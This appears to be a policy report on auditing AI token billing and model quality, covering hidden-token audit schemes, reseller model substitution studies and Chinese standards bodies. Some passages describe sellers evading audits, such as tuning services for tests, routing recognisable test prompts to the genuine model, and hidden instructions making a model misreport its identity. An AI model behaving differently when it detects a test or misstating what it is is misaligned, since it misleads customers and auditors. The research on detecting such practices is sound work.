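*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) identifies two risks when a seller's work is hidden. The seller can overstate how much work it did or quietly lower the quality. The paper proposes that sellers commit to records of their internal steps, which an auditor could verify later without exposing trade secrets. Only the first risk concerns the token count, but the amounts can be large because reasoning tokens often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one, according to *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

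*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that Google, like OpenAI, charges for these tokens. Sellers have reasons unrelated to billing for hiding the text. Competitors could use it to train similar models, attackers could study it to get around safety measures, and it may contain private information. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the count without reading all of the text.

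CoIn, the system that Sun and colleagues designed, relies on a cryptographic commitment, which works somewhat like a sealed envelope:

1. The seller cuts the hidden text into blocks and converts each token and block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. From these numbers it computes hashes, short codes that change if the data change. It combines the hashes in pairs until one code remains, and gives that code to the auditor.
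3. If a customer complains, the auditor asks for the numbers behind a random selection of tokens and blocks and checks that they match the code.
4. Two small neural networks estimate whether the tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. This is meant to catch a seller that pads the text with junk.

Sun and colleagues report that CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills on average when the seller had added three fake tokens for every real one. When fake tokens made up 10% of the text, it detected only 40.1%. The lower figure matters more in practice because a seller trying to avoid attention is unlikely to quadruple its bills.

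Tested separately, the two networks wrongly rejected about 12% and 17% of honest samples. A full audit combines several checks, so its rate of false alarms will differ. The hashes take very little computation. The auditor sees the numbers for less than 40% of the blocks and less than 4% of the tokens themselves. From these, the researchers could reconstruct the gist of the hidden text but not its wording. A seller that fails the audit may have to disclose the full reasoning to justify the charge, so a false alarm could force an honest company to reveal what it wanted to keep secret.

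*Predictive Auditing* proposes a less intrusive system, PALACE, which uses only the prompt and the answer to estimate how much reasoning a request should have needed. It flags a bill that is far from the estimate. Bai and colleagues found that actual token use varies widely even between runs of the same task, so the estimate has to be loose.

Hoque and colleagues tested both systems against a seller determined to cheat, and both failed. Wording the same answers at greater length raised PALACE's estimate of the amount of reasoning by 30% on average. The auditor also learns from examples that the seller provides, and corrupting these raised the estimates by 247% on average.

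CoIn did worse, since in the most permissive setting the simulated seller inflated its token counts by 1,469% on average and still passed. That would turn a correct bill of $100 into one of about $1,569. The commitment proves only that the seller has not altered the text since handing over the code, not that the model wrote the text while answering the question. When the auditor chose a new relevance test after the commitment, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%, which makes cheating harder but still possible.

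In all these cases, the auditor relies on evidence from the company under audit. Trusted hardware could reduce that dependence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs approved software and signs the results with a key the computer's owner cannot read. If only a counting program runs inside it, the seller can still feed it invented reasoning and get a valid signature. To prevent this, the model itself has to run inside, or the seller has to prove mathematically that the computation took place. Customers would then have to trust the chipmaker instead of the seller. Hoque and colleagues recommend this approach but did not build such a system.

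### Receipts for every call

Agents also make bills harder to verify, because one bill may cover dozens of calls that pass through a reseller. Suppose a customer authorises two calls, and the reseller bills the first twice and leaves out the second. The receipt is genuine and the sum is correct, so checking each line would not reveal the problem.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system for verifying token bills. The customer signs an authorisation that limits spending and the number of calls. For each call, the reseller and the company running the model both sign a record of the handover. An auditor then matches every accepted call to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. Each receipt lists separate token counts for newly processed input, cached input, text written to the cache, reasoning and output. The parties fix the version of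 the price list before the call runs.

In one set of tests, TokenProv's auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent bills. Across five models, servers with TokenProv handled 94% to 107% of their usual traffic, and the extra processing took 54–66 milliseconds per request. These speeds are for signed receipts, which prove who reported a count but not that the count is right. To check the count itself, TokenProv needs trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof.

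The seller can wait to produce the proof until somebody asks for an audit. In a test with eight calls, this cut the customer's delay from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. The seller still has to produce the proof if there is an audit, and has to keep the underlying records until then.

### What has gone wrong with real bills

The overcharges described so far took place in researchers' simulations. Reports from live services show billing errors but little evidence of deliberate fraud.

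One recent billing error favoured customers. *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI admitted undercounting use of two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, since their launch on 17 November. After the correction, subscribers would reach their usage limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. If "40% faster" means that the same work now uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, OpenAI had been recording only about 71% of Astra use.

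OpenAI did not charge for the difference and gave paying subscribers a one-time reset, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). The error affected subscription allowances, not per-token invoices, but it shows that a major seller's meter can be badly wrong for about a week.

Other errors overcharged customers. In July, *Anthropic's Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* (Sohail, 2026) reported that the developer's dashboard had shown a balance of $0.00. A customer would notice an error that large but could easily miss a 3% error on an ordinary invoice. *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (Business Today, 2026) reported that billing errors had led to an estimated $1.7 million in overcharges. Such errors do not show that anyone falsified a token count.

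The most systematic check of real bills covers resellers that offer many companies' models through one account. For *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues bought access to OpenAI's GPT-4o from ten resellers. They multiplied each reseller's reported token counts by its published prices and compared the result with the amount charged. Eight bills matched, and the other two were 7.6% and 62.8% too high.

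These two resellers charged more than their own figures justified, which a customer could discover with a spreadsheet. The other eight bills matched, but that doesn't show the token counts were right, because the comparison used the resellers' own counts. One of the eight reported about 365,000 output tokens and billed for exactly that number, while the other nine resellers reported between 197,000 and 227,000 for the same questions. It may have served a different model or produced longer answers, and a customer can't tell which from the bill alone.

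A seller can also inflate a bill while reporting every token correctly, by making the model write more than it needs to, for example through a hidden instruction to elaborate. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 15 services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT models. Each service was sent 20 questions twice, once with an added request for a longer answer. In seven services the answers barely grew, so something might already have been lengthening them.

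None of the four services offering the older GPT-4o mini triggered the alarm, but seven of the eleven offering other models did. False alarms averaged below 2% in the researchers' controlled tests, which would mean fewer than one among 15 services. However, six of the seven only just reached the threshold. The models other than GPT-4o mini may also respond differently to the test, which the researchers had calibrated on four smaller models with public weights. Chen and colleagues say the result does not prove deliberate padding by any seller.

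Wang Yuntao complains that some sellers in China bill cached input as fresh. With Wang's figures (10% billed as cached instead of 90%) and the prices in the example bill, 20,000 input tokens would cost 0.037 yuan instead of 0.011, more than three times as much, even if the seller counted every token correctly. This is an engineer's description of the market, not the result of an audit. If it is accurate, Chinese customers may benefit more from rules on cached tokens than from protection against false splits.

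### What would a useful metering rule contain?

The evidence points to six minimum elements. This list is an analysis and does not come from a Chinese draft.

1. A published tokenizer for each version of a model. For visible text, its standard count should be binding. A seller that keeps its tokenizer secret could offer a counting service instead, but customers would have to trust it.
2. Itemised categories for fresh input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning and output, with the price that applied to each. The seller should also identify any instructions it added and any failed requests it charged for.
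3. Retained logs. The seller should keep a signed record of each request at least until the deadline for objecting to the invoice has passed.
4. A stated error tolerance, both for single requests and for the whole bill.
5. Independent testing, through anonymous purchases and inspection of the seller's records.
6. A route for disputes, with deadlines for producing evidence and paying refunds.

The first two would be enough to check the visible text and the arithmetic with existing technology, but not to verify hidden reasoning or the share of input that came from the cache. For those, an inspector has to examine the seller's logs, which could themselves be false unless the model runs on trusted hardware.

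Storing logs for a year in case of a dispute also creates a new privacy risk for customers, because hidden reasoning can contain medical details or business secrets. The seller could keep the counts and hashes for the full year and delete the text sooner, but an auditor could then no longer examine the reasoning.

Software that counts the tokens in a finished text should not make random errors, so the tolerance for visible text can be close to zero. A limit on the monthly total alone would miss large overcharges offset by small undercharges, the weakness that Hoque and colleagues exploited. With a 1% limit on each request, a seller could still add 0.9% to every bill and collect an extra 9,000 yuan a day on daily sales of 1 million yuan. The rule should therefore also require that errors do not consistently favour the seller.

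A small sample is enough when the inspector can tell for certain whether a count is right. If a seller inflates one request in a hundred, a random sample of about 300 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one inflated request. For hidden reasoning, the available tests are much less certain, and most of the bills they flag could be honest. Suppose a test catches 95% of inflated bills and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 100 out of 10,000 bills are inflated, the test flags 95 inflated bills and 495 honest ones. A flag should therefore lead to an inspection of the records rather than an automatic penalty.

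The seller holds nearly all the evidence in a dispute, so it makes sense for the seller to bear the burden of proof. If it cannot produce the log for a charge by the deadline, it should refund the charge. Few customers will complain about a request that cost four fen, even if the same fault affected a million others. The rule would therefore need to let customers combine their claims, or require the seller to correct every affected bill once one customer has proved the fault.

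## How can the quality of tokens be tested?

Tests of how quickly and reliably a service delivers tokens are easy to run. Testing which model produced the tokens and whether the answers are right is much harder when the customer sees only text. Beijing's plan for the token economy is specific about speed and efficiency but vague about model identity and the correctness of answers.

### Why billing needs quality evaluation

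Liu Liehong promised standards for evaluating quality as well as for metering and billing. The published summary of his speech doesn't include a reason, but a likely one is that customers need to compare quality as well as price. If every seller counted tokens correctly and followed the same billing rules, customers could easily compare prices but still wouldn't know how good the model was. That could make it easier for a seller to win customers from honest rivals by secretly running a weaker model and charging a little less.

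As Hu Jianbo told CCTV News, the value of a token depends on the model, the data and the task. A test can compare models and, through their answers, the data behind them, but it can't measure how much a task matters to a customer. Because the same 1,000 tokens might summarise a court ruling or suggest names for a pet, a quality score can't establish what a token is worth.

Quality can also vary when the model is supposed to be the same. Chen Guangming, the Beijing official who ruled out state pricing, told *Beijing Daily* that users who reach one model through different channels get answers of vastly different quality. Ten days later the newspaper compared tokens to ore, saying that the model determines the ore's quality and the factory affects only how efficiently workers extract it. Studies of real services support Chen's view, showing that the way a company runs a model can change its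 answers.

### What the service measures reveal

The city's planned grades for token factories rely mainly on four measures, in addition to the number of models a factory supports.

| Measure | Definition | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Tokens produced per second | How much work the chips get through | How fast each customer receives an answer |
| Time to first token | Delay between a request and the start of the answer | Queues and slow processing of the input | How long the rest of the answer takes |
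| Power usage effectiveness | The site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses | Electricity spent on cooling and other overheads | How many tokens the chips produce per kilowatt-hour |
| Cache hit rate | Share of input tokens reused from earlier requests | How much repeated work the factory avoids | Whether customers receive the cached price |

A machine can produce more tokens in total while serving each customer more slowly. In the earlier batching example, a machine that combines 50 requests produces 2,500 tokens a second, and each customer receives 50 of them. With 500 requests, it produces about 4,500 tokens a second, but each customer receives only nine. A grade based on the factory's total throughput would be higher for the second arrangement.

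A short time to first token is useful in a chat, but it can be misleading for a model that reasons before it answers. Suppose a service starts generating after half a second and produces 50 tokens a second. If the model first writes 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the customer waits more than 40 seconds for a visible word. A grading standard would have to specify whether to measure the time to the first hidden token or the first visible one.

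Power usage effectiveness measures the efficiency of the building more than that of the chips. A factory with a ratio of 1.1 uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours on overheads for every kilowatt-hour of computing. If its old chips need 0.6 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, the site uses 0.66 in total. A factory with a worse ratio of 1.4 uses only 0.42 if its chips need 0.3. Electricity per million tokens would be a better measure, provided both factories ran the same model.

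The cache hit rate depends heavily on a factory's customers. Agents send the same text repeatedly, while people with one-off questions do not, so two equally good factories can have very different rates. The rate could still be useful for checking bills, because a factory that reported a hit rate of 90% for its grade would find it hard to explain bills that treated only 10% of input as cached, the practice that Wang Yuntao complained about.

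These four metrics don't measure whether an answer is correct, so a service that answered every question with the same wrong sentence could score well on all of them.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, where Wang works, launched a platform in June that monitors services from outside. It tests more than 100 models on over 30 Chinese and foreign platforms several times a day from several places, according to the *Economic Information Daily*. It mainly uses the three measures Wang proposes for speed and reliability. Outside monitoring improves on the figures sellers publish about themselves, but a request can succeed technically and still produce a false answer. Wei Kai, who heads the institute's AI research, acknowledged at the launch that tokens from different models contain very different amounts of "intelligence".

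Beijing's plan calls for a separate system to evaluate token quality. According to *Economic Daily*, software companies and outside evaluators would build a testing platform together and fund it by selling services such as advice on evaluation and software that sends each request to a suitable model. This creates a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that earns money by directing customers to certain models or advising the companies it tests has a reason to favour those models or companies.

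### The Beijing factory's benchmark

iSoftStone, the information technology company that built Beijing's first token factory, released a performance benchmark when the factory opened on 10 June. The benchmark is open source, so other operators can run it too. According to the company's press release, it defines the characteristics of models that run for long periods and under "chaotic" loads, presumably requests of irregular size and timing. The release also mentions standardising the way customers monitor quality. DoNews, in a machine-written brief, describes the benchmark as having three successive levels.

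Testing under irregular loads is sensible because a service that is fast at night may slow down badly when thousands of agents start work in the morning. But iSoftStone also sells tokens, and a company that writes its own test can choose conditions that suit its equipment. Independent engineers would need to repeat the tests on several factories before buyers could treat the benchmark as a neutral standard.

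The factory's published results are hard to interpret. At the launch, half of all tasks received a response within six seconds and 90% within ten, with fluctuations of no more than 20%, according to the Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau. A month later, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026) described half of the tasks as "completed and delivered" within six seconds. It is therefore unclear whether six seconds is the time taken to start an answer, which would be slow, or to finish one, which would be fast for a long answer. The launch reports also don't give the model or the length of the requests and answers, so readers can't compare the results with another factory's.

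The slowest tenth of responses matters a great deal for agents because they make many requests in a row. If each request has a 10% chance of taking more than ten seconds, and delays are independent, an agent that makes 50 requests has a 99.5% chance of at least one such delay. A benchmark for agents should therefore also report the slowest 1% of responses and the time taken to complete a whole task.

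In September, *Beijing Daily* reported that the factory's performance fluctuated by no more than 2%, a tenth of the June figure. The factory may have improved that much, or the newspaper may have used a different measure or made a mistake.

### Substitution and compression

Model substitution means serving a cheaper or altered model under the name of the one the customer pays for. A seller can switch to a smaller model or compress the original. The usual form of compression, called quantisation, stores the model's weights less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits.

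A compressed model is also cheaper to run, because the chips have less data to load for each token. In the batching example, halving the loading time from 10 to 5 milliseconds cuts the machine time per token for 50 combined requests by a quarter, from 0.4 to 0.3 milliseconds. Compression is a normal way to save money, and many customers would accept it for a lower price, but it is a problem when the seller doesn't tell them about it.

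Customers can't inspect the weights, so auditors have to work from the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that many later studies build on. A model that receives the same prompt many times gives a characteristic spread of answers, and the test checks whether a service produces the same spread as a trusted copy of the model:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, such as the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and collects around ten continuations of each from the trusted copy and from the service.
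2. A program compares continuations of the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token.
3. It combines the average similarities into a single distance between the model and the service.
4. It shuffles the two sets of continuations together many times and checks how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

The distance in step 3 is

distance = S(model, model) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(model, service)

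where S is the average number of matching positions. Suppose two continuations from the true model match in 12 of 50 positions, two from the service also match in 12, and one from each matches in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the service ran the true model, mixed pairs would match as often as the others and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with compressed or otherwise altered models, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models, but detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

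Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. The services came from nine companies. Eleven of them produced different text from the weights that Meta had published, and in some cases the text differed more than a different model's would have.

The test detects a change in behaviour but not its cause, so it doesn't show that the companies behind those 11 services were cheating. Setting a model's randomness incorrectly, for example, can also change the spread of its answers. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the work before publication.

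### What text-only tests miss

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well several tests work when a dishonest seller tries to avoid detection. They trained programs to distinguish text by original models from text by compressed versions, using 10,000 samples of each. The programs were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction to give a false name usually worked.

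The statistical test also failed when the seller cheated only part of the time. When one answer in five came from the compressed model, the test raised an alarm in about 5% of audits, roughly the rate for an honest seller. On smaller models, it caught fewer than 20% of cases even when every answer came from the compressed version. Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4% is therefore not a general detection rate for compression.

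Compression is hard to detect, but the harm it does to customers can depend on the model and the task. Cai and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.8% after. A customer who used it for similar questions would hardly notice the difference. But on difficult mathematics problems, compression reduced a smaller Llama model's score from 20.4% to 15.2%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. The safest rule would require sellers to disclose compression and let customers decide whether a lower price makes up for it.

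The probabilities that the model assigns to each token are better evidence, because even small changes to the weights affect them. But an auditor needs an identical copy of the model for comparison, which rules out models with secret weights, and many sellers provide few probabilities or none. Even with the same model, the probabilities vary slightly depending on the chips and software used.

Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware (the protected computing described earlier) the most robust solution. The chip can sign a statement that it ran particular weights, and the customer can compare this with a code that the model's developer publishes. When they ran a small Llama model this way, the server produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at a time, and 15% fewer with one request at a time. A busy factory could probably accept the slowdown, but no seller has to offer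 such proof unless a contract or rule requires it.

### A five-cent audit

A newer and much cheaper test relies on biases in how language models make random choices. When asked for a random number, a model tends to pick some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a service five such questions 50 times each. Each question asked for a choice from a short list of items such as letters, numbers or colours.

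Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 70% of its answers. Fifty answers should then contain about 35 sevens. The service might return only 20, but the genuine model would produce a result that low in only about one of every 100,000 sets of fifty answers. The researchers calculate a similar probability for each of the five questions and combine them into one result, giving the most weight to the questions with the largest differences.

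The experiment covered 16 models, each compared with the other 15. For the four models studied most closely, the 250 requests led to the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit of these models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. The auditor also needs a reference profile of each model, which cost at most 96 cents and can be reused for many audits.

The test is so sensitive that it can flag an honest seller. When the researchers told a DeepSeek model to answer in lower case, the test rejected the service in at least 99% of audits, even though it was running the right model. Even a neutral standing instruction can change the pattern of answers. Sellers often add hidden instructions, so a standard that used this test would have to require sellers to disclose them or switch them off during an audit.

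The method can also estimate the share of requests that a seller sends to a cheaper substitute. In simulations with an even mixture of two models, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and less than two with 2,500. These estimates assume that the seller treats test requests like any others. But five strange questions repeated 50 times each are easy to recognise, and a dishonest seller could send them to the genuine model while sending ordinary customers' requests to the substitute.

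### Audits of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of real substitution. It covers resellers that offer foreign models without the developers' permission. Customers use them to save money or because the official service isn't available where they live, as with OpenAI's in China. The study found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three popular ones between September and December 2025.

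Their main tool sends prepared questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 services, 11 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. When the researchers tested the tool on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3% of services that used the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. They also ran Gao and colleagues' test, which missed about 19%.

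The 46% figure probably overstates deliberate cheating. In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to make that switch, so careless routing or a wrong match is more likely.

A tool for identifying models matched two resellers' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model with nine billion weights. But those versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which such a small model could hardly do. Either the tool was wrong, or the resellers used different models for different requests.

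Other results are stronger evidence of poor service. All three resellers appeared to offer the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have limited the model's reasoning to save money. A shared supplier or a technical fault could also explain the similar drop at all three. A service can therefore pass an identity test and still give much worse answers than the customer paid for.

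Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between what a reseller charged and how much accuracy it lost, though 24 services are too few to rule one out. They compare the situation to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so sellers of good cars struggle to get a fair price. The findings don't apply directly to Chinese token factories, because the study excluded official services and resellers that disclose their suppliers.

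### Effective tokens and completed tasks

Some Chinese commentators would prefer to count only useful tokens. Liu Yong, who heads a financial research institute in Beijing, told Xinhua that the quality and efficiency of producing "effective tokens" is what matters now. Chen Guangming complains about the opposite, wasted tokens, which he describes as "idling" (空转).

It is difficult to decide which tokens are effective. A model may use 3,000 tokens on an approach that fails and 500 on one that works, but the failed attempt may have helped by ruling out a mistake. An inspector who reads the reasoning can identify obvious waste, such as an agent opening the same file ten times, but can't classify every token as useful or useless.

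Cost per completed task avoids this problem because it ignores how the model got there. If customers retry failed tasks and each attempt has the same chance of success,

cost per completed task = (charge per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

The table compares two invented services. In the last row, an employee spends five yuan's worth of time checking each attempt.

| | Service A | Service B |
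|---|---|---|
| Charge per attempt (yuan) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task, without checking (yuan) | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Cost per completed task, with checking (yuan) | 11.00 | 6.44 |

B is the better buy even though A's attempts are nearly 40% cheaper, because the success rate matters far more than the token price once the cost of checking is included. Similarly, based on the medical exam results, each correct answer from the resellers' Gemini would cost about 2.3 times as much as one from Google if both charged the same price per question.

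Somebody still has to decide whether a task was completed. Automated tests can check software, though bad code sometimes passes them. A customer service agent may close a complaint that the customer considers unresolved. The seller has a reason to count that as a success, while a buyer who pays only for successes has a reason to call it a failure. An independent evaluator can apply one definition to every seller, but its results are useful to a buyer only if the tasks tested resemble the buyer's own. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small Qwen model almost equalled GPT-4o mini on difficult science questions (43% against 45%) but solved far fewer competition mathematics problems (3% against 14%), a difference that a buyer would miss by looking only at the science results.

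Measuring success is also slower and more expensive than measuring speed. An evaluator needs about 700 tasks per service to distinguish reliably between success rates of 90% and 85%, and has to repeat the tests whenever the seller changes the model.

Sellers can tune their services for any test that affects their sales. They can train a model on the published tasks, give the evaluator's account the fastest chips, or allow more reasoning when a request looks like part of a test. An open-source benchmark such as iSoftStone's makes this easier, although it also lets outsiders check the results. As a compromise, evaluators could buy access anonymously, mix new tasks with ordinary requests, and publish the tasks after the results are final. Sellers could then challenge a bad grade without having seen the tasks in advance.

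## Who will write the standards, and how binding can they be?

The standards that Liu Liehong promised will most likely come from TC609, the national committee for data standards, and they will most likely be voluntary. But on 4 December 2026, two weeks after Liu's speech, another government body, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a notice that requires data-centre companies to count tokens accurately when they bill for them, with penalties for those that don't.

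### The bodies involved

TC609's charter divides control of the committee among three organisations. The Standardization Administration, which runs China's national standards system, leads the committee and approves its members. The National Data Administration guides its work and recommends its chair. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs the secretariat, which organises the drafting and checks the texts. The institute belongs to the industry ministry, so the National Data Administration relies on another ministry's staff for daily work.

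The committee dates from October 2024 and has 88 members, according to the China Electronics Standardization Institute's *National Technical Committee 609 on Data of Standardization Administration of China* (2025). Its remit covers data resources, data technology, the circulation of data, smart cities and digital transformation, but does not mention billing for AI services. Billing fits the remit best if a token is a way of delivering data, which is how Liu describes it. His language about the value of data may therefore also strengthen his agency's claim to the subject, though no official has said so.

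| Body | Formal role | Work on tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration | Guides TC609 and recommends its chair | Promised standards for metering, billing and quality |
| TC609 | Drafts national standards for data | Published a draft definition of the token |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Approves national standards and oversees metrology, the science and law of measurement | Issued a guideline on measuring AI in general |
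| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Licenses telecom and data-centre businesses and supervises their billing | Requires accurate token counts and runs billing pilots |
| Industry alliances | Write standards for members and anyone else who adopts them | China Telecom has formed one |

The market regulator and the Standardization Administration are closely linked and jointly approve national standards. The alliance in the last row has a commercial interest in the outcome. State-owned China Telecom sells tokens, and Shijie Wang writes that it created the alliance to build standards around itself.

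These remits overlap. A separate government guide to standards for the AI industry, translated by CSET, puts data in the industry's foundation layer with computing power and algorithms. A token service could therefore fall under the rules for data or for AI, and also under telecom rules if it runs in a commercial data centre.

If two standards bodies defined input use differently, a company subject to both would have to keep two sets of figures. In the example bill from the first section, the customer sent 5,000 fresh input tokens and 15,000 cached ones. One body might count all 20,000 as input use, and another only the 5,000 fresh ones. TC609's charter allows liaison officers from other organisations to attend meetings and make suggestions, but not to vote.

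### What the industry ministry already requires

The ministry's notice, *关于规范互联网数据中心业务计费管理工作的通知* (2026), covers billing for data-centre services. The ministry signed it on 24 September and published it ten weeks later. It is addressed to provincial telecom regulators, the three big state telecom operators, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and data-centre companies.

The notice lists the quantities that companies must bill correctly. Most are familiar from cloud computing, such as the hours a rented server runs and the amount of data a customer stores. The list also includes the number of tokens used in calls to large models. The notice gives special attention to token billing for long, multi-turn conversations and for agents whose charges combine several services, because these often cause disputes. Companies must publish their rates clearly, charge according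 to them, itemise their bills and warn customers about heavy use.

Provincial regulators are to monitor billing through online platforms, technical spot checks and company reports. If a company evades supervision or harms customers with an inaccurate billing system, regulators can summon its managers, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. They can also blacklist the company if the law classes its conduct as dishonest. The notice does not mention fines or refunds, and it does not set token prices.

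According to the ministry's official explanation, pilots of token billing began in Beijing, Zhejiang, Anhui and Guizhou in August 2026, before the ministry signed the notice. They are meant to standardise what companies count, verify token use, look for billing risks and record the lessons. The pilots are probably the most advanced official work on token metering in China, although the ministry has not published their results.

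It is less clear how many sellers the notice covers. It applies to "relevant" operators of data-centre services and lists tokens under computing services. It plainly covers a cloud company that sells access to models from its own machines, but a model developer that rents all its machines and has no data-centre licence might argue that the notice does not apply to it.

The notice also asks companies to explore a "scientific and unified" billing unit for data-centre services, an aim an official repeated to Xinhua on the day of publication. The billing unit could become the most direct source of conflict with the data agency, which already calls the token a settlement unit. The ministry has not said its unit will be the token, and a unit that also had to cover storage and server rental might be quite different.

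### From a first draft to a national standard

TC609 can act fairly quickly by issuing a technical document, a type of guidance meant for fields that change too fast for ordinary standards. Its trial procedure has six main steps:

1. A government body, company, research institute or testing organisation proposes a subject to the secretariat.
2. The secretariat forms a drafting group that includes users, managing bodies and other interested parties.
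3. The group does research and trials, consults experts and writes a draft.
4. The secretariat invites comments from the public, the relevant authorities and TC609's working groups, generally for 30 days.
5. After revisions, a panel of experts reviews the text. If the experts can't agree, they vote.
6. The chair and deputies consider the final version, and the secretariat publishes it online.

The whole process should take no more than a year, and a project that takes longer ends automatically. Once a document is more than two years old, the secretariat reviews whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

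A text passes if at least two-thirds of the voting experts support it and no more than a quarter oppose it. With twelve experts, a text passes with eight votes in favour, three against and one abstention. If the abstaining expert votes against it instead, the text fails, even though two-thirds still support it.

The same proportions apply when TC609's full membership votes on national standards, and at least three-quarters of the members must take part. If 66 of the 88 members vote, 17 opponents, less than a fifth of the committee, can block a draft. Companies can nominate members, so sellers of AI services may hold some of those votes. A rule on a contested point such as cached tokens would therefore probably need their acceptance.

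TC609 may recommend turning a technical document into a national standard if the text is mature, the industry accepts it and it suits the whole country. The Standardization Administration would then have to approve a project, and the text would go through another round of comments and review.

Standards that an industry association has already published can also become national standards through a faster process. In January 2026, the Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) announced plans to adopt 76 such standards. The first on the list, a specification for the Chinese wireless technology SparkLink with Huawei as its lead drafter, has a six-month schedule. By contrast, the first two of the 195 projects that the Standardization Administration (国家标准化管理委员会, 2024) approved in a July 2024 batch, a new standard and a revision, have schedules of 18 and 16 months respectively.

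| Route | Time from approval of the project | Finished, if the project starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| TC609 technical document | Up to 12 months | By January 2028 |
| New national standard | 18 months in the example | July 2028 |
| National standard adopted from an association | 6 months in the example | July 2027 |

The dates in the last column are calculations, not official forecasts. If TC609 wrote a technical document first and then an ordinary national standard, the two projects would take about two and a half years. Whoever already has a finished text has an advantage on the fastest route, so a company like China Telecom has good reason to start early.

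### Mandatory and voluntary standards

Chinese law distinguishes several kinds of standard, and the letters before the number usually show which kind a text is.

| Kind | Prefix | Who issues it | Do companies have to follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | National government | Yes |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | National government | Only if a law, contract or purchasing rule requires it |
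| National guidance document | GB/Z | National government | No |
| Industry standard | Varies, such as YD/T for telecoms | The ministry in charge | As for GB/T |
| Group standard | T/ | An association or alliance | Only members and others who adopt it |

The token standards are much more likely to be recommended than mandatory. The government reserves mandatory standards for health, safety, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. Officials could argue that honest billing is one of those basic needs, but nothing in Liu's published remarks suggests that they plan to. A mandatory standard would also be risky while companies are still changing how they count tokens and bill for caching and reasoning.

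Even a guidance document can receive strong official support. In April 2026, the market regulator approved 16 such documents on grading the intelligence of AI devices (*关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告*, 2026). It then launched the series jointly with the industry and commerce ministries, according to the CCID research institute (赛迪研究院). A token standard could start the same way, with no legal force but with three ministries encouraging companies to use it.

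### How a voluntary standard gains force

In June, Shijie Wang predicted in a Jamestown Foundation publication that token standards would become de facto benchmarks for government procurement, cloud use at state-owned companies, and industry certification. The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it differs across the three areas.

Using procurement to promote voluntary standards has clear political support. In October 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for more references to voluntary standards in industrial policy, government purchasing and bidding, the China Electronics Standardization Institute reports. A city buying an AI service for its offices could admit only bidders that meet a token standard. Other sellers would break no law but would lose the city's business. Li was speaking about standards in general, and buyers do not yet have a national standard for token metering to cite.

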